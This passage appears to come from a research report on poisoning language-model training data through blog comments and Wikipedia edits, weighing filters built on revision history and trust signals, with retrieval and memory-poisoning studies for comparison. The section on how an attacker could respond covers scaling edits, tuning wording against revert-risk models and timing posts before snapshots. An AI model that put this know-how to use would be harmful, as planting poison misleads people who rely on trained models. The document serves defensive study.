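Some evidence suggests that unwanted text gets through in practice. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the vocabulary of several GPT models, which reflects the text their developers collected. More than 40% of the longer Chinese entries were terms from pornography or online gambling. The people who published the pages containing these terms were presumably trying to attract customers, not influence a model.

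### Comments compared with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for *Olmo 3*. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after most of the filters.

If somebody commented on every page that allowed it, the poisoned share of the filtered corpus would be higher than 0.13%, because the filters remove clean pages too. The early filters alone cut 84.6% of the crawled pages for *Olmo 3*. That would raise the share to at least 0.9%, assuming that the later removal of repeated text affects poisoned and clean pages equally. But each comment is a small part of its page. Web documents in Dolma 3 average about 840 tokens, so the comments would make up roughly 0.05% of the tokens, close to Wikipedia's 0.04%.

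An attacker would need to post about 170 million comments to match Wikipedia's 6.67 million documents, which nobody could do. Controlling every Wikipedia article is equally unrealistic, so both percentages are upper bounds.

Document share also understates Wikipedia's weight in training, mainly because developers don't treat all documents equally. In Dolma 3, selection for the final mix cut web pages more heavily than encyclopedia articles, which raised Wikipedia's share of documents to 0.11%. *Olmo 3* also states that valuable but small sources are better kept for midtraining, a later stage that uses less data. A source used there has more influence than its share of the main corpus suggests. Article length isn't a reason, because Wikipedia's share of tokens in Dolma 3 is smaller than its share of documents.

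Wikipedia's share also varies between corpora. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous model in the series, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about 0.09% of the pretraining tokens, roughly twice their share in *Olmo 3*.

### What the poison did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models to test whether comments that reached the corpus would affect them. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

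To measure the effect, the team gave each model 20 new questions about each pair of rivals and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that uses example conversations.

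| Parameters | Raw model, 0.001% poison | Raw model, 0.1% poison | Tuned model, 0.001% poison | Tuned model, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, larger raw models shifted more, probably because they trained on more text and therefore more poison. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000 poisoned tokens at 0.001% and shifted by 11.1 points, while the smallest model trained on about 260,000 at 0.01% and shifted by 9.5. As with backdoors, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training text.

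This gives a first idea of how much text it takes to change a belief. At 50 tokens a comment, 260,000 tokens is 5,200 comments, and an attacker would have to post about 130,000 to get that many into the corpus. That is roughly twenty times as many as the attacker needed for 250 poisoned pages.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. With so few test questions, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

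Zhang and colleagues had found that belief manipulation did survive post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different tuning data and measured preferences differently. Graf and colleagues also used only 40 poisoned passages per experiment, so at the highest dose the largest model would have seen each one roughly 26,000 times. It may have memorised the wording without learning a general preference. Neither study establishes what would happen in a leading model, which is far larger.

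The first poison format looked like a chat transcript, so a filter could easily catch it. Removing the speaker labels made little difference to the raw models, which still shifted by 17 to 20 points at the highest dose. After tuning, the shift without labels was 9.0 points in the smallest model and slightly below zero in the largest. The passages without labels were still questions followed by answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain encyclopedic sentence would work as well.

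### Advertisements and rewritten text

An attacker could also buy advertising space to put text on many sites without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction can't read. None of the readable text came from an advertiser.

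Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether this removes poison, the team asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages and a backdoor's trigger phrase in 6.7%. False claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Quality filters probably have the same bias. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of artificially constructed poison, an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. Fluent false claims get past both defences more easily, so to catch them a builder has to find out where they came from.

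### Substitutes for an edit history

Repeated crawls of the same page are the closest substitute for a revision record. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new user comments appear between one crawl and the next, but didn't test this. On the Tarnwick blog, two crawls would show that the comment was new and the post unchanged. On a busy site, nearly every page would have new comments, so the flag would provide little information.

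A better rule might be to keep only text that appears in two crawls several months apart. Like a holding period, this would exclude spam that the site's owner deleted between the crawls. It would not help on an abandoned blog, where nobody deletes spam. *Olmo 3* started from 104 Common Crawl releases, which could have supported such a check. Its deduplication kept only the most recent copy in each group of near-identical pages, much as the usual Wikipedia download keeps only the current revision.

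*Domain age and ownership* are evidence of who controls a site, but an old domain can have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset. A recent change of owner is therefore a better warning sign than a young domain. The study measured how exposed the datasets were and didn't test ownership as a filter. Such a filter wouldn't help against comments, because the commenter doesn't own the site and an old, respectable blog is an ideal place for an attacker to post.

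*Content hashes*, which Carlini and colleagues recommended as a defence against swapped files, have had more testing. They tested them on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the available images, most of which had presumably only been resized or re-encoded.

Security agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend hash checks for AI training data, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. These checks suit datasets that are lists of links. Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so an attacker has less opportunity to swap the text after collection. A comment posted before the crawl would be part of the hashed page.

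Hashes can also serve as a list of approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this in a system that looks up building rules to answer questions, rather than in pretraining. Excluding unlisted documents was the most effective defence in the study, though some poison still got in through summaries the system had built from them. The list also couldn't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new regulation. It works only if somebody has approved each document, and nobody can do that for billions of web pages.

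The most direct defense against this attack is to separate comments from the main text, which existing tools can do. Resiliparse, the extraction program behind Dolma 3, has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, according to its documentation, *HTML2Text*. Trafilatura, another common program, includes comments by default, but *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) turned them off. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or other material. To reduce computation, they ran it on only about 0.4% of pages and applied the resulting rules to pages with the same layout.

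A builder has to separate comments from the rest of the page during extraction, while the page's code is still available. *Organize the Web* (2025) used language models to classify pages from the address and text alone. The models had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, so the paper merged the two categories. None of these projects reports testing whether separating comments keeps poison out. Forums would need a different rule, since they consist entirely of users' posts.

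Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. That would penalise bloggers for what strangers might write under their posts.

*Agreement across independent sites* could help with false claims, which the other checks can't detect. The best evidence comes from research on the stored memories of AI agents. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a proof that checking content or tracing its lineage isn't enough if an attacker can pass text through a trusted source. Attacks in that study failed completely when the system fixed each item's origin when storing it and required corroboration before trusting the item more. The web has no such record of origin, and none of these studies tested agreement between sites as a filter for pretraining text.

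It is also hard to establish that sites repeating a statement are independent of each other. Exact copies made up 67% of the pages that entered deduplication for *Olmo 3*, so counting those sites would mostly measure copying. The Pravda network runs dozens of sites that republish the same material. An attacker with a commenting program can make 250 unrelated blogs appear to agree, unless the builder has separated the comments from the posts.

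A filter that requires a second source would also remove true statements that only one site reports. If only the local blog covered the Tarnwick fine, the filter would drop the blogger's report along with the false comment below it.

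## Filtering a corpus with revision data

A corpus builder can trace any sentence on Wikipedia to the editor who added it and check whether that editor has made other misleading edits, which isn't possible for a blog comment. Most builders of recent open corpora don't do this. Those who keep some revision data use it to identify or date the text. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filters pretraining text by edit history and measures how much poison the filter removes.

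### What current corpora keep

*The Common Pile v0.1* takes the newest version of every page, which other editors have had the least time to check. *Olmo 3* filters its web pages by one provenance signal, a list of banned words in web addresses, which removed about 1% of the pool. This filter can exclude bad sites, but it can't remove a bad author's text from an otherwise good site.

Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025), an open dataset of 61.6 million Wikipedia pages in 325 languages, includes each page's revision number and the date of its last change. In one sample record, the date shows that an article on a Soviet tank corps had not been edited since July 2023, two years before the August 2025 snapshot. But the dataset has no field for the editor or the revert risk, and it leaves out most reference sections. Its filters check for pages in the wrong alphabet, English text on non-English wikis, and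 very short pages.

Two research projects show that parts of a revision filter are practical, although neither was designed to detect manipulation. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) built training sets that contain only what was known by a given year, using the revision of each Wikipedia page that was current at the cutoff. Some revisions in the 2020 set dated from before 2006 because nobody had edited those pages since. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied filters meant for messy web text to every non-English Wikipedia. The filters removed a large share of the text, including placeholder articles and text in the wrong language, yet models trained on the remainder mostly matched or outperformed models trained on everything.

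The closest precedent is the use of WikiTrust to choose article revisions for offline copies of Wikipedia. In 2009, The Signpost quoted the Wikimedia Foundation's Erik Möller, who hoped WikiTrust could be used to guess the "best recent revision" of each article for such copies. Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team had to check its early 2010 offline release for vandalism with a script and by hand, which delayed the release considerably. For the next release, in March 2011, the team used WikiTrust to choose the revisions and thought the result was largely free of vandalism. The team gives no error counts, and it was trying to avoid only vandalism.

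### What Wikimedia Enterprise supplies

AI companies that pay for Wikipedia data can get much more than an ordinary dump contains. Wikimedia Enterprise's partners include Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. There is no public evidence of whether any of them uses the service's "credibility signals" to filter training text. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists these signals, and the most relevant ones are:

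| Signal | What it contains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Revert risk | Estimated chance that somebody will revert the latest edit | Covers one edit |
| Editor | Name, edit count, user groups and start date | Covers only the latest editor |
| Previous revision | Its number and length | No text or author |
| Watchers | How many users follow the page | Some may be inactive |
| Reference need | How badly the text needs more citations | Doesn't check whether a source supports the text |
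| Reference risk | Combined unreliability of the page's sources | One bad source among many hardly changes it |
| Maintenance tags | Counts of notices such as "citation needed" | English only at launch |
| No-index | Marks new pages that nobody has patrolled | Ends after 90 days |
| Reviewed | Whether a reviewer has approved the revision | Most useful on wikis that review routinely |

Nearly all of this describes a single revision, but Wikimedia Enterprise advises that a single revision, even one by the most trusted editor, "cannot significantly signal trust", because trust comes from several later revisions.

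In the invented Tarnwick case, a record from 1 April would show a new account, an edit count of 12 and a page that had just shrunk. But if an established editor fixed a comma on 5 April, a record from 6 April would show that editor's name, long experience and low revert risk, even though the court fine would still be missing from the page.

The free dataset on Hugging Face covers only English and French, and its format leaves out the watcher count and the previous revision's length, so a builder can't calculate even the net change in size.

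Page length is useful because it can reveal an edit much larger than its comment suggests. In a sample record in the data dictionary, a bot's edit has the comment "Reformat 1 archive link" and a revert risk of only 16%, but the page is 65,416 characters shorter than the previous version. This discrepancy may be an error in the sample, but a corpus builder would want to investigate a real record like that.

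Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the revert-probability score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one. This works on busy pages, but on a quiet page the next edit may be a year away and will probably leave a bad sentence in place.

Builders also have to choose their own revert-risk threshold, because the 15% false positive rate that Wikimedia often accepts is meant for edits that a person will check. On Welsh Wikipedia, a test reported on Wikimedia Phabricator found that this rate corresponded to a score of just 0.11. The false positive rate is the share of good edits that are flagged. *Extension:ORES/AbuseFilter variables*, a guide for Wikipedia's administrators, wrongly describes it as the share of flagged edits that are good, which was 72% for the multilingual model at a similar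 false positive rate (a precision of 28%).

### Choosing a revision

A better filter would start by choosing an older revision. The simplest rule is to take the newest revision that stayed current for at least N days. On a busy page, though, every recent revision may be replaced within a day, and the rule would then select one that is years old. A more practical rule takes the newest revision that is at least N days old and that nobody has reverted.

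With N set to 30, a builder working on 1 April would get the 16 January revision of the Tarnwick article, which includes the court fine. On 1 May, the bad revision would be old enough to qualify, but the 15 April revert would exclude it. With N set to 14, a builder working on 14 April would get the bad revision.

A holding period, like those of Carlini and colleagues, helps only if somebody reads the page. The watcher count roughly indicates whether anyone does. Thirty days without a revert is decent evidence that an edit is sound on a page with 500 watchers, but almost none on a page with no watchers. A corpus builder could therefore require a longer wait on pages with few watchers, or send them to a later step. The edit that removed AGRA's "Evaluation" section lasted four and a half years, so it would have outlasted any reasonable holding period.

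Some wikis, including German Wikipedia, use software called Flagged Revisions, which lets experienced editors mark a revision as reviewed. A corpus builder could take the last reviewed revision from these wikis instead. Reviewers mostly look for obvious vandalism, so they might well approve the Tarnwick edit. On a captured wiki like the Croatian one, the people distorting the articles would also be the reviewers.

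This step takes little compute. The builder can choose the revisions from the public revision table alone, and pages that nobody has edited for N days need no change. For the other pages, the builder has to fetch older text, much of which will be in the previous month's snapshot.

The larger problem is that old text can be worse than new text. If an editor removed a false accusation or somebody's home address on 30 March, the filter would put it back. Wikimedia Enterprise's data includes a visibility field that shows whether administrators have hidden a revision's text, but the field doesn't flag ordinary corrections. A builder should never restore a hidden revision.

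### Tracing and weighting passages

The revision a filter chooses may contain sentences by hundreds of people. WikiWho, a research tool, traces each word to the revision that first added it. It compares every revision of a page with earlier ones and labels only the new words with the new revision. Words that match keep their original label, even if somebody deleted and restored them. On the Tarnwick page of 1 April, WikiWho would attribute 48 of the 16,910 bytes to Brookfield77.

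This step takes the most resources to run on a whole corpus, because it needs the full text of every revision. A builder could limit it to pages that other signals flag, or to subjects where errors matter most. The plan for WikiTrust 2.0, a proposed rewrite of the old system, was to begin with pages on subjects such as medicine and election candidates.

Once each passage has an author, the builder can give less weight to text from new accounts and from accounts that Wikipedia later banned. Doing this for whole pages achieves almost nothing. If Brookfield77's text counts for a tenth of its normal weight, the page's weight is:

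1 − 0.9 × 48 / 16,910 = 0.997

The weight has to apply to the passage itself, for example by shrinking the passage's effect on each training update. If the effect of poison depends on its total weight, which nobody has tested, giving each poisoned document a tenth of the usual weight would raise the number an attacker needs for a simple backdoor from 250 to 2,500.

Honest newcomers' text also counts for only a tenth of its normal weight. Targeting accounts that were later banned is fairer, but the builder has to download the block list again before each training run.

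Weighting can't repair the Tarnwick article, because the problem is a deleted paragraph. To find deletions, the builder has to run the tracing on the earlier revision, list the old passages that disappeared, and check who removed them. A long-standing paragraph removed by a nine-day-old account, or by one that was later banned, is a good candidate for review. Restoring such paragraphs automatically would reverse many sensible deletions.

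### Reviewing linked accounts

The last step is to find accounts that share unusual pages, sources or wording, and send their edits to a human reviewer. Removing the edits automatically would be a mistake, because this step could flag groups like the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, whose edits are factual according to Brazilek and colleagues. A reviewer could check the sources and keep the text.

Reviewers cost far more than computing time. They need to know the language and something about the subject, and they need a rule against publishing the names of accounts they suspect.

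### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a filter examines 1,000,000 revisions, of which 100 are poisoned, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are invented figures. The filter would flag 80 poisoned revisions and about 1,000 good ones:

precision = 80 / (80 + 1,000) = 7.4%

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Original case | Five times as many poisoned edits | 40% recall | 15% false positive rate |
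|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned revisions | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned and flagged | 80 | 400 | 40 | 80 |
| Good but flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 29% | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| Poisoned and kept | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Even the error rates in the original case would be too high for a wiki. English Wikipedia gets a million revisions in less than six days, so a bot with these rates would revert about 170 good edits a day. By comparison, people undo only about 14 of ClueBot NG's reverts a day.

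If a filter wrongly rejects the latest revisions of 1,000 pages, those pages will be a few weeks or months out of date in the corpus. Adler and colleagues tolerated a far higher rate of false alarms in the version of WikiTrust that picked revisions for static copies. They expected it to catch more vandalism in practice than in tests because it could choose the best of several revisions.

A builder could probably also have people check the flags. At ten minutes each, 1,080 flags would take 180 hours, or about a month of one person's time. With a 15% false positive rate, the same check would take 25,000 hours.

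The 80% recall is the least realistic number. ClueBot NG caught about 40% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and vandalism is much easier to recognise than careful poisoning.

### Who loses text

An average false positive rate of 0.1% can hide a much higher rate for some editors. Suppose that newcomers made 50,000 of the million revisions and received 800 of the 1,000 false flags. Their rate would be 1.6%, compared with 0.02% for everyone else.

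New articles have no older version to fall back on. A corpus builder could use the no-index mark to leave out unpatrolled articles, but the mark expires after 90 days even if nobody has patrolled them. This filter would keep an honest newcomer's article out of one or two snapshots, and a paid editor could get past it by waiting for the mark to expire.

Smaller languages lose more text to filtering because they have fewer signals. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, the reference scores started in March 2025 with six European languages. A filter that treats a missing score as a bad sign would penalise every other language.

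Survival is also a weaker signal on some of these wikis. In *FineWiki*, Cebuano Wikipedia has 5.6 million pages, about twice as many as German Wikipedia, but only a third as much data. Bots created most of the Cebuano articles, and many have probably never had a human reader who knew the subject, so an edit could last for years without anyone approving of it. A builder might do better to check the quality of such an edition's text first, as *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* did, and use survival only on pages that people edit.

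The filter would reject good edits to articles about breaking news because those articles change so quickly. Wikimedia Enterprise's sample record for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics shows an edit that simplified one cell of a summary box. The editor had an account almost two years old and more than 1,600 edits, and 527 people were watching the page, yet the revert risk was 72%. A 30-day wait would avoid relying on that score, but it would leave out the first month of a war or an election. That gap matters more if a model's developers advertise its recent knowledge than if the model comes out a year later, when it matters little.

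### How an attacker could respond

An attacker who knows that the filter catches 80% of poisoned edits can make five times as many. As the table shows, 100 would then get through, as many as without a filter. In general:

edits needed = poisoned revisions wanted / (1 − recall)

Getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take 1,250 edits at 80% recall, but only about 420 at 40%.

The extra edits make the campaign easier to find. In the original case, a reviewer would have to check about 14 flags to find one poisoned revision, but only three or four with five times as many edits. Each poisoned revision found also identifies an account whose other edits the builder can recheck, including those the filter missed. An attacker could spread the edits over more accounts, but would then have to create and age them all.

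The formula assumes that each edit is caught or missed independently, which overstates the filter's effectiveness. An attacker who tests wordings against the public revert-risk models could reduce recall for that campaign to nearly zero, and would then not need five times as many edits. The attacker can also post everything 31 days before a snapshot.

### Tests in agent memory and retrieval systems

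The closest measured evidence comes from systems that look up stored text to answer questions. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), Karunanidhi tested a memory store for AI agents that gives each item a trust level based on its source, such as the user or a web page. Karunanidhi added 360 false statements in plain language, 1.2% of the store. A content filter rejected none of them, and the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%.

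The store ranks items by adding a score for trust to a score for similarity to the question. A trusted item's head start, measured in similarity, is:

head start = trust weight × difference in trust / similarity weight

At the normal settings, the head start was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements still won because they repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Karunanidhi then raised the head start to 0.544.

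| Test | Accuracy without trust weighting | Normal weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements untrusted, everything else trusted | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| The same, with 19% of the store harmless but untrusted | 32% | – | 70% |
| No false statements, but the correct answers untrusted | 86% | – | 4% |

The 70% overstates the benefit, because the harmless untrusted items were all irrelevant to the questions and hiding them also removed distractions. The last row shows a more serious problem. When the only good evidence came from an untrusted source, the higher weight hid all of it. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering its score, but hasn't built this. A corpus builder could similarly cap new accounts' share of the text on a subject. If a newcomer were the only person to have written about a village, their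 text would then stay in the corpus.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* uses a stricter rule, a list of approved building standards. Without any defence, false passages changed the answers to 33 of 150 questions. The list caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data, although a variant lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points. Another defence, which checked answers against the cited evidence, worked mostly by refusing to answer. It refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions and lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points, so a low attack rate means little without a measure of the accuracy lost on clean data.

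Accuracy didn't fall when the list blocked a genuine amendment, but only because the amendment's wording got in through the system's summaries, as the poison had. Text can get past a corpus filter in similar ways. If developers generate practice questions from Wikipedia before they filter it, a sentence that the filter removes can survive in the questions. Common Crawl may also contain copies of the same article from other sites.

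These results don't transfer directly to pretraining. A retrieval system gives the model only a few passages, so one false passage can decide an answer, and a trust weight slightly too low to change the ranking has no effect. In pretraining, passages don't compete for a few places, so halving a passage's weight might weaken its effect even if it wouldn't have changed a ranking. But an operator can delete a bad memory from a retrieval system in seconds, whereas removing a sentence's influence from a trained model may require retraining it.

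The trust labels were also more reliable than any a wiki can offer. In the memory tests, the attacker could not change an item's label, and in the building-standards test, someone had drawn up the approved list in advance. On Wikipedia, an attacker can earn a good label with a few hundred useful edits.
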